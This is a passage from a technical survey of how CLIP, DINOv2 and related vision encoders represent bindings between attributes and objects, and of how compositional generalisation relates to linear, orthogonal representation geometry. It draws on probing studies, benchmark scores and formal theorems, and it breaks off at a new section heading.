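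GPT-4.1 does much better than any of the contrastive models. Zhu and colleagues scored each pair by how likely the model was to answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the caption. They also used MMVP-VLM, which tests visual details, and ColorSwap, which has 300 examples with captions that exchange colours between objects. These are the group scores, with no self-training:

| Model | Winoground | MMVP-VLM | ColorSwap |
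|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 5.19 | 12.00 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 22.96 | 30.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 68.15 | 91.08 |

Zhu and colleagues did not include GPT-5 because in September 2025 it did not provide the probabilities their method needs. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its scores probably understate what frontier models can do in late 2026. GPT-4.1's ColorSwap result is still strong evidence of binding, because a model that only listed the colours and objects present would fail every example.

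## Binding attributes to objects: behaviour, probes and geometry compared

CLIP is poor at choosing between "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a red sphere and a blue cube", yet linear probes can recover from its image vectors which colour goes with which shape. To explain how both can be true, we start with the ways of building a scene's vector that can preserve binding.

### What a sum of concept vectors loses

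Suppose a model has a vector $u$ for each concept and represents a scene by adding up the vectors for the concepts in it. Then

$$z(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}} = z(\text{red sphere, blue cube}).$$

The order of addition makes no difference, so the two scenes have exactly the same vector. Anything that depends only on this vector is also the same for both, including its similarity to a caption and the output of any probe, however powerful. The model could still name all four concepts perfectly. If a model's vectors are only approximately sums of this kind, the two scenes can differ, but only in the part that the sum leaves out, so that part must contain all the information about binding.

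Now suppose that the model adds up vectors for whole objects instead, with $v(\text{red, cube})$ for a red cube. The two scenes differ by

$$D = v(\text{red, cube}) + v(\text{blue, sphere}) - v(\text{red, sphere}) - v(\text{blue, cube}).$$

If each object vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector, the colour and shape vectors cancel and $D$ is zero. To preserve binding, an object vector must include a component that depends on the combination of colour and shape. Multiplication is a simple way to get one. Let red and cube each have the value $+1$, let blue and sphere each have $-1$, and give each object the product of its two values. A red cube and a blue sphere then have $+1$ each, for a total of 2, while a red sphere and a blue cube have $-1$ each, for a total of $-2$.

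A sum of object vectors can therefore preserve binding, but the model might still lack compositional structure. It could take each object vector from the hundred-entry table described earlier instead of using a rule to build it from concepts.

### Recognising concepts and recognising objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, define binding by two conditions on a model's scores. Let $S(s, q)$ be the similarity between the vector for a scene $s$ and the vector for a query $q$, such as "red" or "red cube". Let $V_i(s)$ be the values of concept $i$ that occur in the scene (its colours, for example), out of all possible values $C_i$. The model recognises concepts if, for every scene and every $i$,

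$$\min_{v \in V_i(s)} S(s, v) > \max_{v' \in C_i \setminus V_i(s)} S(s, v').$$

In words, every colour in the picture must score higher than every colour that is not in it, and likewise for shapes. The model recognises objects if the same holds for whole objects, where $O(s)$ is the set of objects in the scene and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of all possible objects:

$$\min_{o \in O(s)} S(s, o) > \max_{o' \in \mathcal{C} \setminus O(s)} S(s, o').$$

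A model binds if it meets both conditions. Eight colours and three shapes give 24 possible objects. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, "red cube" and "blue sphere" must both score higher than the other 22. A model that only lists concepts can reject 20 of those, because each has a colour or shape that is absent from the picture, but it has no basis for rejecting "red sphere" and "blue cube".

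The study distinguishes two ways of meeting these conditions. In cross-modal binding, the model's own image-text similarity scores meet them. In uni-modal binding, the scores come from a probe trained on one encoder's vectors. Checking for cross-modal binding is a behavioural test that changes only the input, while checking for uni-modal binding is feature identification.

### CLIP's captions and CLIP's vectors

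Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested CLIP on synthetic pictures of single objects, pairs of objects, and spatial relations such as a cube behind a sphere. CLIP could combine a colour and a shape for single objects, but its performance dropped sharply when the task required binding. The single-object result is weak evidence of binding, since a list of concepts is enough to describe one red cube. They also tested models that build linguistic structure into how they combine word vectors, and even the best of these performed at chance level.

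In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors alone and on its text vectors alone. In both cases the probes recovered which attributes belonged to which objects, so the vectors do contain binding information. By the derivation above, neither encoder can be only adding up concept vectors. They attribute CLIP's failure to poor alignment between the encoders, and found that a linear transformation of the text vectors reduced it.

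A linear correction can succeed even if the encoders don't share a rule for binding, because a linear map can fit arbitrary pairings. The smaller CLIP models use 512-dimensional vectors. If a dataset has 96 kinds of object with linearly independent text vectors, some linear map will send each of them to any image vector we choose. Evidence that the encoders share a rule but express it in different coordinates would have to come from colour-shape pairs that the researchers left out when they fitted the map.

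### Rebuilding scenes, with a random network for comparison

Uselis and colleagues examined how CLIP's vectors store the binding that the probes find. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for the scenes that contain it, then approximated the vector for each two-object scene by adding the averages for its two objects. One of their datasets, PUG:SPARE, has 7,392 photorealistic scenes of two animals, with 12 colours and 8 species. The sums accounted for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, or 84% when each object had a separate average for each position. For caption vectors, the figures were 90% and 92%.

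Vectors for single concepts did nearly as well when the averages allowed for position, and explained 71% of the variance for images and 84% for captions. CLIP's vectors for different scenes therefore differ mostly because the scenes contain different concepts. Changing the binding moves the vector only a little, which may be part of why CLIP confuses swapped captions.

The study also scored the rebuilt vectors in two other ways. A probing score measures how often a linear probe ranks both of the scene's objects above all others. A retrieval score measures how often the rebuilt vector is closer to the right scene's real vector than to any other scene's. Uselis and colleagues ran the same tests on an image encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing. These are the results on PUG:SPARE, along with the results of probes on the original vectors:

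| | Random weights | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, original vectors | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Probing, rebuilt vectors | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Retrieval, rebuilt vectors | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The random network scored 0.71 on the probe without any training, while guessing two animals out of 96 would succeed about once in 4,560 attempts. A probing score far above chance therefore does not show that a network has learned to bind. The picture already contains the information about which animal has which colour, and random weights don't destroy it. The probe then learns from labelled examples which vectors go with which animals. Only the improvement from 0.71 to 0.88 can be attributed to CLIP's training.

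The rebuilt vectors give the probe an easier task because averaging removes variation in things like the background, and the experimenter uses the labels to choose which averages to add. The probe therefore partly recovers information the experimenter put in, which probably explains why the random network's score rises to 0.90. Retrieval is a harder test because it compares the rebuilt vector with real ones, so the retrieval gap between 0.25 and 0.93 is much better evidence that training gave CLIP's vectors an additive structure.

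The random network also helps to interpret an ablation. Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene and trained new probes on the remainder. Subtracting CLIP's concept vectors for PUG:SPARE images reduced concept recognition from 0.95 to 0.06, but object recognition only from 0.88 to 0.73. This is possible for the same reason as in the toy example with ovals and rectangles, where a linear probe could identify the combinations but not the layout. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both scores almost to zero. They attribute the probes' success to the object vectors, but the random network showed the same pattern. Subtracting its concept vectors reduced concept recognition from 0.78 to 0.06 and object recognition only from 0.71 to 0.66, so the pattern alone can't be evidence of anything that CLIP learned.

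As a control, they also subtracted the vectors of the wrong objects, using a random permutation to match each object with a wrong one. This should not help, but for a text encoder with random weights it raised object recognition from 0.59 to 0.93, probably because each object always loses the same wrong vector, which makes the object identifiable. The control does show that subtracting vectors of a similar size need not harm the probe, but it is not neutral.

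### Replacing one object with another

If a scene is a sum of objects, subtracting one object and adding another should produce the vector of a different scene. To turn a red cube into a green one, Uselis and colleagues computed

$$\tilde{z} = z - v(\text{red, cube}) + v(\text{green, cube}).$$

They tested this on CLEVR pictures with eight colours and three shapes. When the two objects differed in both colour and shape, the edited CLIP vector was closest to the intended scene essentially every time, and a probe decoded the intended objects from it 98% of the time. Object vectors from single-object pictures also worked, with a retrieval score of 0.97, so an object's vector can to some extent be reused in a new scene.

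The edits worked much less well when the two objects shared a colour or shape. Retrieval fell from 1.00 to 0.38 and probing from 0.98 to 0.77. With vectors from single-object pictures, retrieval fell to 0.08. This is a serious limit, because binding is hardest when objects share features. The study suggests that the two objects' contributions overlap, so it is hard to change one without affecting the other. For example, CLIP may represent "red" about equally strongly whether a scene has one red object or two. Subtracting the red cube would then also remove most of the "red" that should remain for the red sphere. That would fit the finding that weaker edits often worked better in these scenes.

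The additive structure also appears beyond simple synthetic scenes. On 625 generated images that look like product photographs, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase, the edited vector was closest to the intended scene 68% of the time, compared with 0.16% for random guessing.

These scores all depend on probes or on distances between image vectors, not on CLIP's own output. A behavioural test would compare the edited image vector with captions. CLIP might fail that test even after a perfect edit, because it often fails to match unedited image vectors with the right captions.

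### Whether a rule builds the objects

Uselis and colleagues use "binding function" to mean a function that takes a description of which colours and shapes form which objects and returns the encoder's vector for that scene. They measured how complex CLIP's binding function is by training a small neural network to predict CLIP's vector from the colour and shape of each object. They tested the network on scenes made only of objects left out of its training, and scored its predictions with linear probes trained on CLIP's real vectors.

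If CLIP combined "green" and "cube" by a simple rule, the imitator should have learned the rule from other coloured shapes and predicted the vector for a green cube. It succeeded with the concepts but rarely with the objects. These are the best scores for each encoder. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on images without captions or labels.

| Encoder | Concepts | Held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
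| CLIP, images | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, captions | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DINOv2, images | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The researchers chose the settings that gave the best test scores, which makes the low scores more convincing. Two other kinds of imitator, both based on decision trees, did no better. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines concepts differently from one combination to another, much like a table with a separate entry for each coloured shape.

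The held-out objects were new to the imitator, but many of them were very likely in CLIP's own training data. The test therefore measures how predictable CLIP's vectors are, not whether CLIP can handle new combinations. The image datasets also contain only 24 or 96 kinds of object, which may have been too few for the imitator to find a rule even if one exists. According to the study, its notion of complexity depends on the choice of imitator.

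CLIP may have trouble with captions because its two encoders each learn a separate code for every combination, rather than a simple rule, which they would be more likely to learn in the same form. Their codes may then disagree on combinations that were rare or absent in training. This is plausible, but the study describes it as a likely cause and does not test it by changing CLIP.

Uselis and colleagues showed that the failure isn't inevitable. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch, one for scenes of up to two objects and one for queries. The inputs were sequences of symbols, not pictures. They controlled which objects appeared in training, and every object in the test scenes was a held-out combination of attributes. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them to recognise the rest accurately. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest version,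 with 125,000 objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30% to 40%.

This is strong behavioural evidence of systematicity, but more data alone may not fix CLIP. The small models were trained on direct questions about objects, and the wrong answers included objects made by swapping attributes within a scene. CLIP's ordinary training rarely includes wrong captions of this kind.

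The same imitation test gave the opposite result on the models that generalised. Even small imitators predicted their vectors for held-out objects well. Uselis and colleagues then tried to describe the rule with explicit formulas. The first adds up concept vectors, and the second also includes products within each object:

$$z \approx \sum_{i=1}^{2} (u_{\text{colour}_i} + u_{\text{shape}_i}) + \sum_{i=1}^{2} v_{i,\text{colour}_i} \odot v_{i,\text{shape}_i}.$$

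Here $i$ numbers the objects and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The purely additive formula identified concepts but not objects, which follows from the derivation. Adding products made it possible to predict held-out objects. A third formula, which multiplies together the vectors of all the concepts in both objects, worked best. The rule is reusable, but it makes the cube's contribution depend on what is beside it, so the scene is no longer a sum of self-contained objects.

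Among about 500 trained models, those that recognised held-out objects better also fitted the third formula better. The results were similar for models trained on pixels, even with noise and overlapping objects. When the researchers fitted this formula to CLIP and DINOv2, object recognition stayed near zero. The evidence that products cause the generalisation is correlational, because nobody disabled the products in a trained model to see whether it stopped binding.

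These results need not conflict with the theorem in the next section, which links generalising to new combinations with linear, orthogonal representations. The formulas that worked have an additive part for the concepts and use products to bind them.

### What linear probes miss

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, argue that linear probes are the wrong tool for measuring binding, because separating all the possible combinations linearly may take an enormous number of dimensions. A small example shows how a linear probe can miss binding completely. Suppose a model labels each concept with its position, so that a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right have the vector

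$$u_{\text{red, left}} + u_{\text{cube, left}} + u_{\text{blue, right}} + u_{\text{sphere, right}}.$$

This preserves binding, since red and cube have the same position. But consider four scenes:

- red cube on the left, blue sphere on the right;
- blue sphere on the left, red cube on the right;
- red sphere on the left, blue cube on the right;
- blue cube on the left, red sphere on the right.

The first two scenes contain a red cube and the last two don't. Each of the eight labelled concepts occurs once in the first two scenes and once in the last two, so both pairs of vectors have the same total. A linear probe for "red cube" must give both pairs the same average score, so it cannot score both of the first two scenes above both of the last two. A quadratic probe can separate the pairs by multiplying "red" by "cube" on each side and adding the results.

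Huang and colleagues measure binding as information. Let $O$ be the list of which possible objects are present in a scene and $Z$ the model's representation. The binding information is

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction error (its cross-entropy) can never be smaller than $H(O \mid Z)$, apart from sampling error, so even an imperfect probe gives a lower bound on the binding information.

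Their pictures are much more crowded than those in the CLIP studies. Each has 18 objects that share six colours and six shapes, and there are about 40 bits of uncertainty about which objects are present. They tested DINOv2's summary vector, which represents the whole image, and its separate vectors for patches of the image:

| Representation | Probe | Information (bits) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
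| Summary vector | linear | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| Patch vectors | attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% |

The linear probe correctly classified whether a given object was present about 82% of the time, only about 10 percentage points better than always answering "absent", which would be right 71.9% of the time.

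Some of the 5.7 bits also come from knowing which colours and shapes are present, which requires no binding. Huang and colleagues subtract the information that a quadratic probe finds about which concepts are present, leaving 0.3 bits, or 0.8% of the possible total. This may subtract too much, because the linear probe may not have read all of that information. Subtracting only what a linear probe finds about the concepts present would leave about 3.1 bits, or 9%. On either calculation, a linear probe misses most of the binding information that the quadratic probe finds.

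The contrast with the success of linear probes on CLIP probably has more to do with the number of objects than with the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. When a scene is a sum of object vectors, a probe for one object also picks up interference from each of the others. Going from two objects to 18 raises the number of interfering objects from one to 17, which makes the typical interference about four times as large if the sources are independent. The two animals in PUG:SPARE also never share a colour or species.

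A linear probe that recovers binding shows that the information is there, so the objection to linear probes does not weaken the positive results on CLIP.

Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe, which used one set of weights for "red", whatever the shape, and one for "square", whatever the colour, and multiplied their outputs to detect a red square. It recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the unrestricted version. This suggests that much of the binding in DINOv2's summary vector has a regular form. That seems to conflict with the finding that no product formula predicts DINOv2's vectors for held-out objects, but this probe was trained on examples of all 64 coloured shapes and tested on new pictures of them. Since it builds "red square" from shared weights, researchers could leave red squares out of its training and see whether it still detected them.

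The patch vectors contain nearly all the binding information, probably because a patch showing part of a red square is a natural place to store both "red" and "square". The attention probe almost always focused on the patch where the object was. These findings are consistent with the better Winoground text score of LLaVA, which uses patch vectors. However, Huang and colleagues prove that processing an image can only preserve or lose binding information, so the raw pixels always contain at least as much as any layer. They acknowledge that the model's later computations may be unable to use what their probes find.

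### Which patches belong together

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and a single object usually covers many of them, so there is also an earlier problem of binding patches to objects. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. The CLIP studies concern binding colours to shapes instead.

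They used photographs with labelled objects. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Quadratic probes reached the following accuracies at each model's best layer:

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Trained on labelled photographs | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
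| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. Li and colleagues infer from its low score that models acquire binding through particular kinds of training, not from the transformer architecture alone.

In a test picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the patches of one car from those of the other. Later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A probe on the last layer alone would therefore underestimate how well the network separates objects.

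To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took the part of each patch's activation that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches. The accuracy of separating individual objects, measured by how well predicted and true outlines overlap, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The network also did worse on its original training objective. Replacing that part instead with the average for the correct object raised accuracy to 37.0%. These tests come closer to behaviour than a probe does, though the researchers retrained the final stage that draws the outlines. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks. A stronger test would also shuffle an unrelated, equally large part of the activation.

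Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, made the probe's task harder by placing two identical blobs close together, so that colour and texture couldn't reveal which patches belonged to which blob. They scrambled each blob's patches, by rotating them or moving them around within the blob's area, and compared the probe's accuracy on whole and scrambled blobs. Guessing is right about half the time.

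| Model | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| CLIP, smaller patches | 91.3% | 81.3% |

After the scrambling, the probe kept about three quarters of its accuracy above chance, so much of its success must come from cues such as how close together the patches are. The drop in accuracy is evidence that the models also use continuity, meaning that an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next.

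The masked autoencoder had the best score here and the worst on photographs. The two studies used different sizes of the model, but the difference in images probably matters more. A model can follow the edge of a plain blob without having learned anything about objects, but with a photograph it may need to have learned that a wheel and a door belong to the same car. So it is safer to conclude that the masked autoencoder did poorly on photographs than that it lacks binding.

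Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the components that detect continuity. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between patches. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more strongly to a neighbouring patch when an outline continued into it than when the researchers rotated that patch. Two untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer, so here the comparison with random weights supports the claim that training produced them. When the researchers ablated the five most sensitive heads before the layer they were probing, probe accuracy generally fell more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. In most models, this difference was larger in at least one layer than when they ablated random sets of heads. They call these results positive but somewhat preliminary, partly because some of the random sets may have included other continuity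 heads. The ablation changes the network's internal state, but the researchers measured its effect with a probe, so they didn't test whether losing these heads would change a model's output.

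## Theory: what generalising to new combinations implies about representations

Pavlick points out that a model can succeed on a held-out combination without representing its parts. To know when success does justify a conclusion about the model's internal structure, we need a measure of how far a set of vectors is built from parts, and an argument that connects that measure to success on new combinations.

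### Predicting a vector from its parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The experimenter first states how each input divides into parts, for example that a red cube divides into "red" and "cube", and chooses a composition rule $*$ and a distance $\delta$ between vectors. An optimiser then looks for one vector $\eta$ per part, such that combining the part vectors comes as close as possible to the model's real vectors $f(x)$. For $n$ objects that each have a colour and a shape, the error is

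$$\text{TRE} = \min_{\eta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \delta\big(f(x),\; \eta_{\text{colour}(x)} * \eta_{\text{shape}(x)}\big).$$

Larger wholes combine step by step along a tree, which gives the measure its name.

Suppose that a model has these vectors for three of four objects:

| | cube | sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| blue | (4, 1) | ? |

If the rule is addition, changing red to blue must add the same vector whatever the shape. For cubes it adds (1, 0), so the blue sphere should be at (1, 2) + (1, 0) = (2, 2). In general,

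$$f(\text{blue sphere}) = f(\text{blue cube}) + f(\text{red sphere}) - f(\text{red cube}).$$

If the model's actual vector is (2, 2), the TRE is zero. If it is (2, 3), the prediction misses by 1. TRE fits the part vectors to all four objects together, and with ordinary distance the smallest possible total error is also 1, so the average is 0.25. The toy joint code for ovals and rectangles has a much larger error. The prediction from three of its points puts the vertical rectangle at (−1, −3), which is 4 away from its actual position at (−1, 1).

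The measure depends on choosing the parts and the composition rule in advance. Andreas proves that if no two inputs have the same division into parts, some rule always gives an error of zero, which counts as perfectly compositional under TRE. The rule can simply be a lookup table that maps each pair of parts to the model's vector for the whole. A low TRE is therefore informative only if the experimenter has restricted the rule. The restriction must also suit the material. Addition ignores order, so for pairs of objects Andreas used $A\theta + B\theta'$, where different matrices, $A$ and $B$, apply to the first and second object.

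In language, grammar suggests how to divide a phrase into parts. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) splits phrases by their syntactic structure and uses the model's own vectors for the two halves, so only the composition rule has to be learned. Andreas applied TRE, with addition as the composition rule, to two-word phrases and compared the errors with human ratings of how literal each phrase is. More literal phrases tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" had one of the lowest errors, while "nest egg" and "lip service" had some of the highest.

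### Low error and good generalisation can come apart

Andreas also tested whether TRE predicts success on new combinations. He trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker sees two objects, each with two attributes, and sends a short string of characters from which a listener must identify the objects. Training left out a third of the possible object pairs. Speakers whose codes had a low TRE showed a smaller drop in reward on the new pairs (a correlation of 0.50 between TRE and the drop). But they also tended to receive less reward overall (a correlation of 0.57 between TRE and reward), largely because some of them had settled on trivial codes, such as always sending the same message, which fits the additive rule perfectly but conveys no information about the objects.

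*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the TRE by its value for randomly assigned parts, because some representations are easier to decompose than others whatever the parts are. A nearly constant code would fit random parts about as well as real ones, so a low TRE would not count as evidence that it is compositional.

A low TRE was not necessary for generalisation either. Two of the codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, but the networks using them earned almost the same reward on new pairs, 0.61 and 0.59 out of a possible 1. This is only a limited reason not to infer structure from behaviour, because neither pair of networks generalised almost perfectly, and a code that fits one composition rule badly may fit another well.

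### Wavelets as parts of an image

Photographs have no grammar to suggest their parts, so Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues adapted Andreas's framework by using a wavelet transform (*Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, 2025). The transform splits a picture into a blurred version and three images of fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. These four images add up exactly to the original. The team gave each one to a vision transformer, combined the final-layer vectors, and checked whether the transformer's classifier still recognised the picture.

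The smaller of their two models classified 79.2% of the original pictures correctly. Simply adding the four vectors reduced this to 13%, but a weighted sum with learned weights gave 77.5%. When they split the pictures further, into seven parts, the weighted sum gave about 51%, compared with 83% for the original pictures.

Purushottamdas and colleagues interpret the four-part result as evidence of approximate compositionality. This evidence seems weak, because the learned rule relied mostly on the blurred image. In one version, the blurred image had a weight of 2.02, while the three detail images had weights of −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18. A slightly blurred dog still looks like a dog, so classifying from the blurred image alone might achieve most of this accuracy, which would be easy to test. The parts are also bands of spatial detail, not concepts like "brown" and "dog", so even a perfect score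 would not show that the model builds a brown dog from those two concepts.

### From successful generalisation to a rectangle

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reason in the opposite direction. They assume that generalisation succeeds and derive what the vectors must look like. Each input has exactly one value for each of $k$ concepts, such as one colour and one shape. A fixed encoder turns inputs into vectors, and gradient descent (with the usual cross-entropy loss) trains a linear classifier for each concept on only some of the combinations. They require three things:

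- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the space gets exactly those labels from the classifiers.
- **Transferability:** whichever permitted training set the classifiers learn from, they label all combinations correctly, including the ones left out.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but stating divisibility separately makes clear that the space must have enough room.

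The theorem covers concepts with two values and two kinds of training set. One kind is any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other has only $k+1$ combinations: a starting combination and the $k$ that differ from it in one concept. In both cases, the vector for a combination $c$ must satisfy

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq j.$$

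The first equation is linearity, meaning the vector is a sum of one vector per concept, so its TRE under addition is zero. The second is orthogonality, so the step from red to blue is at right angles to the step from cube to sphere. With two colours and two shapes, the four vectors must form a rectangle.

The proof is easiest to follow for these four objects, where a training set consists of any three of them.

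1. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. One can scale the classifier so that the nearest training points on either side score exactly +1 and −1.
2. Train the colour classifier on the red cube, red sphere and blue cube. The blue cube is the only blue object, so it must score −1. Leaving out a different object each time makes each of the four the only example of its colour in turn. Stability makes all these classifiers identical, so every red object scores +1 and every blue object −1, whatever its shape. By the same argument, every cube scores +1 for shape and every sphere −1.
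3. The classifier's direction follows the shortest line from the lone blue cube to the segment joining the two red objects. This line starts at a cube, so the shape score cannot rise along it. When the red cube is the lone red object, the shortest line runs to it from the segment joining the two blue objects. This line ends at a cube, so the shape score cannot fall along it. Stability makes the two lines equal in direction and length, so the shape score does not change at all, and both lines must join the blue cube to the red cube.
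4. The same reasoning for spheres gives the same step from blue to red, so the four points form a parallelogram. Since this step leaves the shape score unchanged, it is at right angles to the shape classifier's direction, which is also the direction of the step between sphere and cube. The parallelogram is therefore a rectangle.

Without right angles, a classifier can fail on a new combination even when TRE is zero. In the table above, a blue sphere at (2, 2) gives a TRE of zero, but the four points form a slanted parallelogram. A widest-margin colour classifier trained on the other three points puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 3.5, halfway between the red cube and the blue cube. It labels everything to the left of that boundary red, including the blue sphere. A correct linear classifier exists, since the first coordinate plus twice the second is 5 for red objects and 6 for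 blue ones, but training on three objects does not find it. Uselis and colleagues prove that for two-valued concepts, linearity and orthogonality together are sufficient as well as necessary.

The theorem may also help explain why the dax systems failed the causal test. If an encoder had this structure, the weight vector of a linear classifier for a two-valued property such as stroke would be exactly parallel to the shift between smooth and fuzzy pictures. One round of INLP would then remove the whole shift, and the system should pass. The dax encoders probably lacked the full structure.

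### What stability adds

Without stability, the conclusion does not follow. Uselis and colleagues construct sets of vectors that linear classifiers label perfectly but that a sum of concept vectors fits poorly, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) as low as 0.32. Each vector only has to be on the correct side of every classifier's boundary, so it can differ greatly from the sum. A probe that classifies every combination correctly therefore does not establish linear structure, and neither does a single success on held-out combinations.

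Stability is a worst-case condition because it requires exact agreement across all permitted training sets. To apply the theorem to a real model, an experimenter would have to retrain the classifiers on many different subsets and compare their probabilities as well as their labels. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed, whereas in practice the encoder learns from one particular dataset. Uselis and colleagues leave approximate and average-case versions to future work, so the theorem does not yet show how close to linear a model must be if it generalises well but imperfectly.

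### How many dimensions this takes

Linear classifiers can label every combination of $k$ concepts correctly only if the vectors have at least $k$ dimensions. To see why, consider just two values of each concept. Each concept then needs one flat boundary, and the $k$ boundaries must divide the space into at least $2^k$ regions. In $d$ dimensions they can make at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

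regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations.

The number of values per concept does not affect this minimum, because ten colours can lie along a single line. Two dimensions are therefore enough in principle for ten colours and ten shapes. A stricter classifier, which gives every match one fixed score and every mismatch another, needs at least $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each, or 19 in this example. In experiments on synthetic data, networks trained with cross-entropy came closest to the minimum of $k$ dimensions, while those trained with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question typically needed about $2k$.

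### Evidence from pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of encoders match this geometry. They used three sets of images with known properties, including one of simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and position. They kept only the directions that linear probes use and rescaled them so that a few large ones could not dominate. They then estimated each concept vector by averaging over all the images with that value, and computed $R^2$ to measure how well sums of these vectors reproduce the image representations. The pretrained encoders scored 0.4–0.6 and random baselines 0.12–0.42, so the encoders are only partly linear.

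To test generalisation, they trained probes on 10% of the combinations and scored them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher $R^2$ tended to be more accurate on the unseen combinations, and an untrained CLIP-type network scored low on both measures. The trend persisted when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where most encoders were nearly 100% accurate. It also appeared when they used text vectors instead of trained probes.

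The theory would lead us to expect this correlation, but there are other possible explanations for it. The main $R^2$ score uses the directions of the same probes whose accuracy it is supposed to predict, so poorly fitted probes could lower both numbers. Some other factor may also make better encoders both more linear and more accurate. Finally, the combinations were new to the probes, but the encoders may have been trained on them.

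The evidence that different concepts have directions at right angles is also mixed. Their average absolute cosine was about 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network, so training seems to bring them closer to right angles. But they are still further from right angles than random directions in 512 dimensions, which would average about 0.035.

### Sums for concepts and products for binding

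In their separate study of binding, Uselis and colleagues found that formulas with products could identify new objects, but a purely additive formula could not. This finding is compatible with a theorem that requires sums, because the theorem is about recognising which concepts an input has, while the finding is about which concepts belong together when a scene contains several objects. The theorem describes each input by a list with one value per concept, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list leaves out how attributes bind to objects.

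One code can serve both purposes. Extend the earlier product example, where red and cube were +1 and blue and sphere −1, by representing each object with its colour value $c$ and shape value $s$ as well as their product $cs$. Adding up the vectors of the objects in a scene gives:

| Scene | Colour | Shape | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| red sphere, blue cube | 0 | 0 | −2 |
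| red cube, red sphere | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| blue cube, blue sphere | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The colour coordinate alone reveals whether a two-object scene contains anything red, since it is −2 only when both objects are blue. Finding a red cube takes all three coordinates, but a linear readout can still do it. For a single object,

$$1 + c + s + cs = (1+c)(1+s),$$

which is 4 for a red cube and 0 for anything else. Adding 2 to the sum of a two-object scene's coordinates therefore gives four times the number of red cubes in it.

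Some tension remains because the same encoder also has to handle pictures of single objects, where a product term keeps the four colour-shape combinations from forming a rectangle. Suppose the third coordinate is $p \cdot cs$, where $p$ sets the size of the product term, and we train a widest-margin colour classifier on the red cube, red sphere and blue cube. If $p$ is above about 0.71, the classifier labels the blue sphere red. If $p$ is 0.5, it labels the blue sphere correctly, but the sphere's score is only a third as far from the boundary as the blue cube's. In this example, a moderate product term violates exact stability without causing mistakes. An encoder could therefore come close to the theorem's geometry for single objects and still use products to bind.

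### Compositionality as a short description

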